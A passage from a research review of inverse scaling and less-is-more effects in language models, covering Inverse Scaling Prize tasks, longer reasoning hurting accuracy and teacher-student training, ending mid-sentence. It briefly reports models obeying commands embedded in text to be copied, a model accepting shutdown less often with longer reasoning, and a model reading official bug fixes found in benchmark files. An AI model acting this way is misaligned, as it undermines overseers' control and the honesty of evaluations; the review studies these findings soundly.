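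The calculation needs one more term than Smithson's, because the later checkpoint may also have better knowledge of the names that the earlier one already recognised. Let c₂ be the later checkpoint's accuracy on pairs in which the earlier one recognised both items, and c₀ its accuracy on pairs in which the earlier one recognised neither. If the earlier checkpoint always follows recognition when it can, and gets a share g of the pairs with no recognised item right, its expected lead in right answers is

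$$n(N-n)(\alpha-c_1)+\frac{(N-n)(N-n-1)}{2}(g-c_0)+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}(\beta-c_2)$$

Suppose the earlier checkpoint recognises 60 of 100 names, with α = 0.75, c₁ = 0.70, g = 0.50 and c₀ = 0.60. The first term gives the earlier checkpoint a gain of 120 correct answers, and the second a loss of 78. If knowledge of the first 60 names hasn't changed, the earlier checkpoint leads by 42 answers out of 4,950. But if accuracy on pairs of those names has risen from 0.70 to 0.75, the third term is a loss of 88.5, and the later checkpoint leads by 46.5. A modest improvement in old knowledge can hide the loss of the recognition cue, so the total score is not enough to test the model.

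The recognition model would explain a fall in accuracy if α exceeded c₁, the earlier checkpoint's direct answers followed recognition, and the later checkpoint lost accuracy mainly on pairs that used to have only one recognised item. A fall across all kinds of pairs, or one that depends on the order of the items, would point to a different cause.

Such a fall might be hard to detect, because the less-is-more effects in Katsikopoulos's calculations averaged only about 2 points, while the accuracy of OLMo-2 13B at four successive checkpoints was 54%, 60%, 68% and 57%. A researcher would need to average over several wordings and neighbouring checkpoints.

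A second model could serve as a control if it were trained on text that mentions large and small items equally often. Recognition would then carry little information about size, α would be close to one half, and any effect that depends on recognition should disappear. Chan and colleagues could train each of their small models in about two hours on four graphics processors. But those models learned to compare countries only after seeing worked comparisons, so the test would have to use pairs absent from the training text.

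## Do larger models do worse because they know more?

Inverse scaling means that accuracy on a task falls as models grow or use more training compute. Much of the evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that ran from June to October 2022. On many of the winning tasks, the larger models had learned more but applied that knowledge to an easier question than the one in the prompt. Many of the smaller models that outperformed them did no better than random guessing.

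### How the contest chose its tasks

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Each entry included at least 300 questions on one task and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then tried the questions on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not test. This made it harder to win with questions that only the larger GPT-3 models happened to get wrong.

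Hired workers also answered at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the marked answers at least 98% of the time. Without this check, a faulty answer key could produce inverse scaling, because better models would disagree with it more often.

The contest drew 99 submissions, and eleven won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize of $100,000, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in real use. Contestants searched for tasks on which larger models do worse, so the results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

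| Proposed cause | Task | What the model has to do | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, errors included | Correct the error |
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | Give the usual ending |
| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol or word | Use the usual meaning |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command |
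| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | Reject it, as people often do |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a pattern at the end | Continue the pattern |
| Distractor task | NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Overlook the "not" |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places |
| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help explain an event | Pick a fact the story already implies |
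| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and stakes | Judge it by its outcome |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the latest example's answer |

McKenzie and colleagues inferred the four causes from the tasks and the results. They did not run experiments that removed one cause at a time, and some tasks could fit under more than one heading. These items illustrate each cause:

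- **Strong prior (Memo Trap).** The prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The options are "heavy" and "fonder". A model that has learned the proverb well is more likely to choose "fonder".
- **Unwanted imitation (Modus Tollens).** If John has a pet, he has a dog. He doesn't have a dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? It does, but people often get this kind of argument wrong, so the training text may contain many examples of the mistake.
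- **Distractor task (NeQA).** The question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A model that knows what a beagle is but overlooks the "not" will choose "dog".
- **Misleading examples (Hindsight Neglect).** David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. Did he make the right decision? He did not, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so judging by the outcome works for all of them.

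### Which trends reversed

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table shows accuracy (%) by model size (billions of parameters). It leaves out Prompt Injection, which has no accuracy score. The published examples all offer two answers, so guessing should score about 50%.

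| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
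| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

Six of the eleven tasks showed U-shaped scaling, in which accuracy first falls and then rises as models grow. Four, including Prompt Injection, still showed inverse scaling, and one improved with size throughout. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

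Better prompts removed much of the problem. With one worked example in the prompt, the four inverse trends became flat or U-shaped. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, the largest model reached 89% on NeQA and 83% on Into the Unknown, and all four models scored above 99% on Modus Tollens.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, models must repeat a sentence without obeying the command inside it. Many model families improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, as they learned to copy the sentence. They then got worse, apparently because they had begun to obey the command.

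Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but below chance on Memo Trap.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the tasks on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were near perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning. Newer models probably do at least as well on most of these tasks. However, the questions have been public for years, so high scores may partly come from models having seen them in training.

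### Do the smaller models have a useful cue?

In the recognition model, the middle sister wins because she can use a valid cue that the eldest has lost. Both sisters have an expected score of at least one half, as long as recognition and knowledge are each right at least half the time. Most of the contest tasks don't work like this.

On Hindsight Neglect, all the models in the contest started near chance, and accuracy fell below chance at around 10²² training operations. Many families followed a similar path on NeQA and Sig Figs. The small models were therefore not using a valid cue. Repetitive Algebra is less clear, because GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse with size, but PaLM started well below chance and improved.

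The below-chance effect that Katsikopoulos derived doesn't explain these results either. It requires a memory with more false alarms than hits, and nothing in the results suggests one.

A score far below chance also shows that a model has information about the right answer. PaLM 62B got 29% of the NeQA questions right, so always choosing the opposite of its answer would be right 71% of the time. Doing the same with the 1-billion-parameter model would be right 56% of the time. The larger model's answers are more informative, even though they are usually wrong. This is the misplaced trust that Good's theorem rules out, and it has a different remedy from the eldest sister's problem. She is right 60% of the time, so reversing her answers would lower her score to 40%.

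The knowledge that misleads a model on these tasks is often useful elsewhere, and may even be necessary for the right answer. A model has to know something about beagles to know that a beagle is not a pigeon. NeQA adds "not" to ordinary questions, so the answer that used to be right is now always wrong. This is like testing the middle sister only on pairs in which the city she recognises is the smaller one. Her recognition validity would be 0 on those pairs, although it is 0.8 over all pairs. Gabriel Recchia, who submitted the Sig Figs task, makes a similar point about it in the organisers' announcement of the winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*. He says larger models are more sensitive to irrelevant features of an answer, but also to relevant ones, which helps them most of the time.

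*Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, in Communications of the ACM, describes another example. James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen gave language models sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails", and larger models were worse at taking "few" into account. Michaelov thinks the larger models have learned more about which words go together, such as "squirrels" and "nuts", and that this outweighs the effect of "few". He doesn't think they understand "few" less well.

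In Anthropic's checkpoints, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression fell as each model trained, at every model size. On Pattern Match Suppression it dropped sharply at around a billion tokens in all but the smallest model, where the drop came later. This would fit a model learning to continue patterns and then doing so even when instructed not to.

Resisting Correction is closer to the recognition model. The smallest PaLM model scored 92.6%, so it was not guessing. It could copy the word from the prompt, which is what the task requires. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8%, still well above chance. Larger models presumably know more about spelling and common phrases, and this knowledge competes with copying.

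But the larger model still has its cue, because the sentence is in the prompt. With another worked example, the largest PaLM model rose from 82.7% to 98.4% and overtook the smallest, which scored 95.2%. The eldest sister could not improve this way, because an example of a correct answer would not tell her which city names the middle sister has heard. Accuracy on Redefine also starts above chance, but it falls below chance for the largest PaLM model, so the comparison with recognition holds for only part of the curve.

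Modus Tollens is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because the right answer to every question is "Yes". The smallest PaLM model could score 100% by always saying "Yes", without understanding the argument, and the next smallest could score 0% by always saying "No". Accuracy also flipped several times while Anthropic's models were training, which could happen if their general preference for "Yes" or "No" kept changing. A test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments would separate this preference from logical skill.

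A better example of unwanted imitation is TruthfulQA, an earlier benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Larger models were less likely to answer correctly. They may have learned more about what people say, which their training rewarded, but the benchmark scores whether answers are true. In terms of Good's theorem, the models have the wrong objective.

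### A simple distractor model

Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped scaling arises when each question contains both a real task and an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium models can do only the distractor task, so they give the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

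A formula can illustrate the idea. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the distractor always leads to the wrong one. Let t be the chance that a model solves the real task. If it does not, let d be the chance that it falls for the distractor. In the remaining cases it guesses and is right half the time, so

$$\text{accuracy} = t + (1-t)(1-d)\cdot\frac{1}{2}$$

The values below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

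| | t | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium-sized model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Larger model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 52.5% |
| Very large model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90.5% |

The medium-sized model is better at the real task than the small one, but it scores 31 points lower. It no longer guesses on most of the questions it can't solve, and guessing would have got half of them right. Accuracy is below chance whenever

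$$t < \frac{d}{1+d}$$

When d is 0.9, a model has to solve more than 47% of the questions to do better than a coin toss. Someone who looked only at accuracy could miss a lot of progress on the real task.

A small rise in t raises accuracy by (1 + d)/2 times that rise, while a small rise in d lowers accuracy by (1 − t)/2 times that rise. At the start, when both are zero, accuracy falls if d grows faster than t. At t = 0.1 and d = 0.8, accuracy falls only if d grows more than twice as fast as t, and d has little room left to grow. Accuracy therefore begins to rise once models start to learn the real task.

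The formula also limits t and d for a given score. Accuracy is at least t and at most (1 + t)/2, which a model reaches if it never falls for the distractor. So if a model's accuracy is a, t is between 2a − 1 and a. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM scored 20.0% with 8 billion parameters and 88.3% with 540 billion. By the formula, the smaller model solved at most 20% of the questions and fell for the distractor on at least 60% of the rest. The larger one solved between 77% and 88%.

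These figures are only as good as the assumptions behind them:

- The distractor always gives the wrong answer. If some questions had the same answer for both tasks, falling for the distractor would sometimes help.
- A model that does neither task has no preference between the answers. Modus Tollens shows how badly this can fail.
- A model that solves the real task always gives its answer to that task, even if it could also have done the distractor task.
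- Models learn the distractor task before the real one. The formula doesn't explain why, so it can describe a U-shaped curve but can't predict how large a model has to be before accuracy recovers.

Accuracy alone can't determine both t and d. Researchers could estimate how well a model does the distractor task by testing that task separately, for example by asking the NeQA questions without "not". Wei and colleagues warn that this would be an imperfect measure, because the two tasks may affect each other when they appear together.

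The same formula can describe Resisting Correction if the guess becomes a valid cue that is right with probability g:

$$\text{accuracy} = t + (1-t)(1-d)\,g$$

With g = 0.93 and t = 0, raising d from 0 to 0.2 lowers accuracy from 93% to 74%, close to the drop between the two smallest PaLM models. In this case the larger model overrides something useful that the smaller model has, whereas at g = 1/2 the smaller model is right only by chance.

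### Inverse scaling in vision-language models

The contest used tasks that people had designed or chosen to show inverse scaling. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions each.

They compared every pair of models within a family on every subtask with at least 20 questions, which gave 10,434 comparisons. For each one, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger model got right. They called it inverse scaling if the difference was at least 5, which happened in 375 comparisons (3.6%). The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons, and by at least 5 questions in 47.9%.

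Selecting only the comparisons that the smaller model won exaggerates its lead. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, with exactly one of them right each time. The smaller model will lead by at least 5 questions about 16% of the time by chance. If a researcher keeps only those results, the smaller model's average lead will be 7.7 questions, although its true lead is zero. The median lead in the 375 cases was 8 questions.

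Chance may not explain all of the cases. The rule for selecting them does not account for the number of comparisons, 10,434, so Saxena and colleagues also applied a statistical correction that does. Only 16 cases remained significant, all with leads of at least 16 questions. By the same standard, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. When they reran six of the strongest cases, individual leads changed by up to 11 questions, but the average lead was 31.5 questions both times. The reruns used the same questions, so they cannot show whether the leads would hold on new ones.

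Faulty answer keys may inflate the number of questions that only the smaller model got right. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 127 such questions and judged, by majority vote, that about 16% had a wrong or ambiguous marked answer. The sample deliberately included many questions that an AI judge had flagged, so the share among all such questions may be lower.

The same kind of selection affects *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which reports 66.1% accuracy for small models and 41.5% for large ones on 115 problems classed as inverse. The gap applies to those problems, not to benchmarks in general, and the title suggests answer length as a cause rather than knowledge.

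Size is also an imperfect measure of knowledge in Saxena and colleagues' study. Models in a family can differ in their training data and in the part that processes images, and some of the larger ones use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller model led by at least 5 questions in just 9 of 666 comparisons.

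### The effect of step-by-step prompting

In the main test, the models had to answer directly. Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to think step by step, using all the questions in the subtask. This gave 66,698 matched questions, counting a question once for each case it belonged to. The smaller model still led by at least 5 in 96 cases (25.6%), while the larger model led by at least 5 in 101. Neither model led by that much in the other 178. The smaller model's median lead dropped from 8 to 0.

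Better reasoning by the larger models explains only part of this change. Their accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the smaller models' fell by 3.9 points, so over 40% of the change in the gap came from the smaller models getting worse. Some of that drop may be unrelated to reasoning, because the smaller models had been selected for doing well with one prompt, and any new prompt would probably have reduced their lead. Rerunning all 375 cases with a reworded direct prompt would show how much rewording alone reduces it.

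The effect persisted most often on tests of perception. It remained in 42% of cases on BLINK, a benchmark that often requires comparing several images, but in only 8% on the main test set of MMMU, which has university-level questions. Written reasoning may help less when a model has misread the image, though Saxena and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Which of the smaller models were guessing?

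Some of the strongest cases resemble the distractor tasks. One BLINK subtask asks whether a camera moved left or right between two pictures. In the rerun, Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters both scored 51.9%, about chance, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 24.1%. Reversing the largest model's answers would make them right 76% of the time, so its answers contained some information about the movement. It may have been reporting which way the objects moved across the picture, which is the opposite of the camera's direction, but nobody has checked this.

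Another subtask asks which of four images is a real photograph, so guessing would score 25%. A 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model scored 23.5%, and a 30-billion-parameter one scored 2.3% (3 of 132 correct). The smaller model again shows no sign of using a helpful cue, while the larger one makes the same kind of mistake almost every time. But the larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so the real difference in size is much smaller than it looks.

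In a third subtask, models choose which of two pieces completes a picture. A Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 80.7%, compared with 60.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Both scores are above chance, as the recognition model requires. But there is no evidence that the smaller model uses a cue that the larger one has lost, or that the larger one knows more about matching pieces of a picture. The smaller model may just be better at this task, in which case the result is not a less-is-more effect.

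## When does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

A language model that reasons for longer considers more before it answers, but its stored facts stay the same. If its accuracy falls, that is not a less-is-more effect in the strict sense, although it raises the same question of how using more information can hurt. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes an agent that has already worked out everything that follows from its evidence.

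When an agent can look things up, longer reasoning can also give it more knowledge. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, at different levels of reasoning effort. On one coding benchmark, the files happened to include the official fix for each bug. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at the highest effort, so part of its improvement with effort may have come from finding the answer.

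### Tasks built to make long reasoning fail

The researchers behind *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* designed or chose tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to hurt, and ran them on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek:

- **Counting with distractors.** You have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle puts a 61% probability on their being a Red Delicious and a Navel. How many fruits do you have? The answer is always 2. Other versions insert irrelevant Python code.
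- **Predicting grades.** The model estimates a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and exercise.
- **Logic puzzles.** The model works out who sits where, or who likes which food, from a long list of clues.

Other questions were about safety-related attitudes and had no factually right answer. On one set of these questions, how often Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning.

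The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they set a budget, which was a number of tokens for most models and low, medium or high effort for OpenAI's. In the natural version, they set no budget, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows the results for three of the models as their budgets grew.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
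|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, riddles | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No marked fall |
| Counting, code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Improved | Little change |
| Logic puzzles | Rose, fell, then recovered | Mostly no clear trend | Fell |

Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks stayed high however long the models reasoned. It also declined only slightly with longer reasoning on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had often done worse than smaller ones.

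In the counting tasks, the models often considered the simple answer partway through, then went back to the distractors. Knowledge can contribute to this, as one variant shows. It worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes, for example by giving the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asking how many rooms there are. Models that recognised the paradox tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy here, especially for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

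### When more considerations crowd out the best one

The grades task most resembles the earlier problem of how many cues to use. Hours of study correlated at 0.73 with the students' real grades, and hours of sleep correlated at −0.10. The next table shows how strongly Claude Opus 4's predictions correlated with each.

| Correlation of predictions with | No reasoning | Longest reasoning | Longest reasoning, 16 solved examples |
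|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of study | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Hours of sleep | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Real grades | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Without examples, the model gave more weight to sleep and less to study as it reasoned. Ranking the students by hours of study alone would have given a correlation of 0.73 with their grades, higher than the model's in any condition. But the errors came from how the model weighted the cues, not from the number of cues, since the 16 examples largely corrected the predictions without removing any cues.

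Claude Sonnet 3.7 also became less accurate with a larger reasoning budget, but Qwen3-32B became more accurate, and several models had no clear trend.

### Are long answers wrong because they are long?

The study's largest drop in accuracy occurred when models chose how long to reason. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. There was no similar drop when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

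*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a likely reason for such gaps. A model that starts on the right path answers quickly, while one that has made a mistake takes longer and has difficulty recovering. Longer reasoning can still help, even when the longer answers are less accurate. In an invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 attempts right straight away. In the other 30 it detects a problem, keeps going and gets 15 right. Its short answers are 100% accurate and its long ones 50%, but if it had stopped early on those 30, it would have got them all wrong and scored 70% overall instead of 85%.

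Harder problems tend to take longer reasoning, so comparing different problems can confuse the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) separates easy problems from hard ones. On easy problems, Qwen3-32B was right 75% of the time when its reasoning was short and 63% when it was long. On hard problems, it was right 22% of the time with short reasoning and 45% with long. Isolating the effect of longer reasoning requires an experiment that assigns the length.

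### Evidence from 2026

No study appears to have repeated the counting, grades and puzzle tasks on models released in 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used the natural method on older models and added irrelevant material to 11 existing benchmarks. When the distractors closely resembled the question, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on every benchmark they tested for this. Without distractors, the results were mixed. Giving the models tools and letting them work in several steps improved scores on questions without distractors but lowered them on questions with distractors.

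The newer models that Sun and colleagues tested show a less consistent pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at the second-highest effort setting and 73 at the highest. At the highest setting, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at the lower one and solved five that it had failed. But each task ran only once per setting, and if changes in either direction were equally likely, at least eight of the 13 would be new failures 29% of the time. In repeated runs on another benchmark, Sun and colleagues found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

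Forecasting provides a counterexample. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents predict real-world events, and GPT-5.5's accuracy rose with its effort setting, levelling off only at the top. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so it may have had more information as well as more time to reason.

### Making large models answer briefly

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* attributes large models' lower accuracy on some problems to the length of their answers. The study tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems in mathematics, reading, science and common sense. Large models did better on 715 of the problems, and small models did better on 115 (7.7%). The averages of 66.1% and 41.5% given earlier are for those 115 problems.

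Seven of the models answered the same 115 problems again, with instructions to be brief or to give only the answer. A brief solution to a mathematics problem, for example, had to be under 50 words.

| | Usual prompt | Brief answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |
| Four large models | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |

Brevity cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models moved ahead on two benchmarks, but these reversals rest on very few problems. Their 7.7-point lead in grade-school mathematics is one problem out of 13, and their 15.9-point lead in science is fewer than two out of 11.

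The study selected the 115 problems after seeing the results, because large models had done badly on them, so almost any new prompt would probably have narrowed the gap, as in the vision-language comparisons. It also chose large models that showed the effect strongly, and two of them, at 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below its own cutoff of 70 billion. It did not test the brief prompts on held-out problems, such as the other 1,370. Selection may not explain all of the narrowing, though, because it should also have inflated the small models' initial scores, and they lost only 3.1 points.

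For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompts also included an instruction to answer with a letter, which the usual prompt lacked. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice, so some of the gain may have come from answers that were easier for the program to read. Testing a prompt with the letter instruction but no limit on explanation length would separate this effect from the effect of brevity.

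### The cue-truncation theorem

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives a formal reason to stop early. In its model, an agent estimates an unknown state s by examining up to K cues, one at a time. Cue j measures s with some error, and its precision (one divided by the variance of the error) is τγⱼ. The agent knows γⱼ, the quality of cue j relative to the others, but it doesn't know τ, which scales the precision of all the cues and of the agent's prior beliefs.

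The agent's prior for τ is a gamma distribution with variance σ². Because τ is unknown, the agent's beliefs about s have heavier tails than a bell curve. The theorem formally requires σ² to exceed a threshold, though Bogdan describes the requirement as heavy enough tails.

The agent minimises expected free energy, a quantity from a theory of perception and action called active inference. In this version, looking at the k-th cue reduces expected free energy by

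$$\Delta G(k) = I(s;\,c_k \mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}) - I(\tau;\,c_k \mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

The first term is the information that the agent expects the new cue to add about s, given the earlier cues. The second is the information it expects the cue to add about τ, and unusually, this counts as a penalty. If the agent is already fairly sure of τ, the penalty is small and it should use all K cues. If σ² is above the threshold, the penalty exceeds the first term after some number of cues k* < K, and the agent should stop there. In one set of calculations with 30 cues, k* fell from 30 to 5 as σ² rose from 0.05 to 2.

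The proof assumes that the penalty per cue stays above a fixed positive amount. But τ is a single number, so later cues reveal less about it, and in this model the penalty for the k-th cue eventually falls to roughly 1/(2k), in natural-log units. The agent stops partway only if the information each cue adds about s shrinks faster than that, for instance because later cues are much weaker or repeat earlier ones. With equally good, independent measurements of one quantity, the k-th measurement also adds about 1/(2k), so the best policy may be to use all of them or none. Bogdan found the same jump from none to all in a simpler version with two states and equally valid cues.

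The theorem concerns expected free energy, not accuracy. Suppose an agent's cues are either all 60% reliable or all 90% reliable, with equal probability, and their errors are independent. Using one cue gives an average accuracy of 75%. Taking the majority of three gives 64.8% in the first case and 97.2% in the second, or 81% on average. The extra cues therefore improve average accuracy even though the agent is uncertain about their reliability. Bogdan acknowledges that replacing free energy with expected utility "would dissolve the FEH result" (FEH stands for the paper's title).

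### When stopping early equals Take The Best

Under a stronger condition, the agent always makes the same choice as Take The Best. Let the cues have validities v₁ > v₂ > … > v_K, and let each cue's weight be

$$L_j=\log\frac{v_j}{1-v_j}$$

Each weight must exceed the sum of all later weights. Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 meet this condition, since they give weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. Validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 do not, because the first weight, 1.39, is less than the sum of the other two, 1.10 + 0.85.

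When the condition holds, the later cues together can never outweigh the first. An agent that starts with no preference and adds up all the weights then makes the same choices as one that stops after the first cue. Ignoring the later cues saves effort but doesn't make the choices more accurate. The condition doesn't involve τ, so the match with Take The Best doesn't depend on uncertainty about reliability. The earlier derivation of the same heuristic, from an extreme prior on regression weights, didn't depend on it either.

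### Has anyone tested the theorem's conditions?

Bogdan tested a prediction inspired by the theorem on seven language models, treating each step of reasoning as a cue. The models answered 45 questions with no reasoning, with about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or with no limit on the number of steps. For 31 questions, the answer marked correct was "cannot be determined". An example from the larger pool is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. The other 14 questions were controls on multiplication and probability.

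Accuracy on the 31 uncertain questions was 77.1% with no reasoning and averaged 64.4% with it. On the controls, it fell by only 1.7 points. In the main statistical model, the estimated drop on uncertain questions was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Three Qwen models accounted for most of the effect. Results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in the same direction but inconclusive, and Phi-3.5 showed the opposite effect. When Bogdan allowed the effect of length to vary between questions, the probability that reasoning did more harm on the uncertain ones was 0.935, just below the main test's threshold of 0.95.

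These results show that reasoning made several models commit to an answer more often. They don't show that the answers were worse, because on the uncertain questions a model that always chose "cannot be determined" would score 100%, while a well-judged forecast about African trade would count as an error. *FutureSim*, by contrast, scores forecasts against what happened.

The experiment also shows that using natural length can mislead. Instructions to reason longer lowered scores on the uncertain questions relative to the controls. But when Bogdan used the number of steps the models actually wrote, more steps were associated with higher relative scores.

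Nobody appears to have measured the theorem's conditions in a reasoning model. Bogdan did not estimate σ², the threshold, the γⱼ or k* for any of the seven, and sorted the questions by type instead of by measured uncertainty. It is also unclear whether a reasoning step counts as a cue in the theorem's sense, since it adds no new observation.

The grades task would be a better place to start, because its cues are explicit and researchers can calculate how well each one predicts. They could vary the number of solved examples, since more examples should make a model less uncertain about the cues, and they could tell the model how many cues to use. With 16 examples, longer reasoning barely changed Claude Opus 4's predictions. This could be because the model was less uncertain about the cues or, more simply, because the examples corrected the weights it gave them.

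## When can a teacher with partial knowledge provably train a better student?

In the recognition model and in regression, the predictor that knows less makes the predictions itself. A teacher affects predictions only through the labels a student learns from, so a teacher that knows less and predicts worse can still produce the better student. Ildiz and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens for a student that fits a linear equation with more parameters than examples. Such a student distorts the information in its labels, and labels with suitable errors can cancel part of the distortion.

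### How the student turns labels into coefficients

The true rule predicts a label from p features:

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + \varepsilon$$

The noise ε has variance σ², and the features follow bell curves centred on zero. To keep the notation simple, assume that they are uncorrelated, and let λᵢ be the variance of feature i, with the highest variance first. (If the features are correlated, the same results hold for uncorrelated combinations of them, and the λ's are then the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.)

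The student has n examples, fewer than its p coefficients. Like Belkin and colleagues' overparameterised models, it fits the examples exactly, using the smallest coefficients that do so. A teacher with coefficients tᵢ labels the examples. If tᵢ = βᵢ for every feature, the student learns from true labels. Every teacher's labels carry the same amount of noise, so no teacher in this model can train a better student just by giving cleaner labels.

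Three quantities describe what the student does with its labels:

- **τ** is the number that solves $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau) = n$.
- **ζᵢ** = τ/(λᵢ + τ) is the share of coefficient i that the student loses. It ends up, on average, with (1 − ζᵢ)tᵢ.
- **Ω** = $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-\zeta_i)^2$ is an average of the shares that the student learns, with more weight on the features it learns well.

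The learned shares add up to n, so the examples work like a budget that the student spends mostly on features with high variance. It learns exactly half of a coefficient when the feature's variance equals τ. With many examples and many features, its expected error on new data, leaving out the noise in the new labels themselves, is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\big(\beta_i-(1-\zeta_i)t_i\big)^2+\frac{\Omega}{1-\Omega}\Big(\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\zeta_i^2t_i^2\Big)$$

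The first part is bias, the gap between the true coefficients and the student's average ones. The second is variance, which arises because the student must fit every label exactly, including the noise and the part of the teacher's signal that it fails to learn. Fitting these shifts its coefficients in ways that vary from sample to sample, so the unlearned signal acts as extra noise.

### The best teacher and the best mask

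If only the bias mattered, the teacher should set tᵢ = βᵢ/(1 − ζᵢ), exaggerating each coefficient just enough to undo the student's shrinkage. If only the variance mattered, every tᵢ should be zero. The teacher that minimises the sum multiplies each true coefficient by

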